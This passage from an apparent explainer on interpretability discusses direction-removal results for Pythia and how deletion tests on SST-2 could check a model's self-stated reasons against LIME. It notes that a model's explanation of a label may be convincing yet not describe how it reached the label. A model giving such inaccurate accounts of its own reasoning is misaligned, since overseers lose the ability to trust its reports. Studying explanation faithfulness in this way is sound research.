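This does not refute the result for Pythia, because Khan and colleagues removed different directions, in one layer instead of all of them, and matching the size of the changes made the removal very mild. They also added a sentiment direction to the vectors, which moved the log-odds on SST-2 about five times as far as the strongest of 50 random directions. The newer models therefore respond to such a direction, but the experiment doesn't show how much they rely on it without intervention.

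### Reasons in the model's own words

Users can also ask a prompted model for its reasons. After labelling a review negative, the model might reply that it chose the label because of the words "dull" and "tedious". This reply is also generated text, and the computation that produces it may differ from the one that produced the label.

Deletion tests can evaluate the words a model gives as its reasons, just as they evaluate an attribution. A fair comparison on SST-2 would delete the same number of words from the same reviews for both LIME and the model's own list, with the instruction unchanged. The model would also have to predict each label before giving reasons, because a request for reasons could affect the prediction.

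A good score would still not show that the model can observe its own workings. An informed guess about which words matter can also do well on such a test, as GPT-4's rankings showed in Lu and Ma's experiment. A useful control would be to ask a second model to explain the first model's label. If the second model's list does just as well, the first model's explanation is not evidence that it has special knowledge about itself.

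Stated reasons have one advantage on sentence pairs, which is that they can describe a relation between words. A model's stated reason for "contradiction" might be that the shop is open in one sentence and closed in the other. If the model still outputs "contradiction" when "shut" replaces "open", that reason is convincing but does not describe how the model reached the label.
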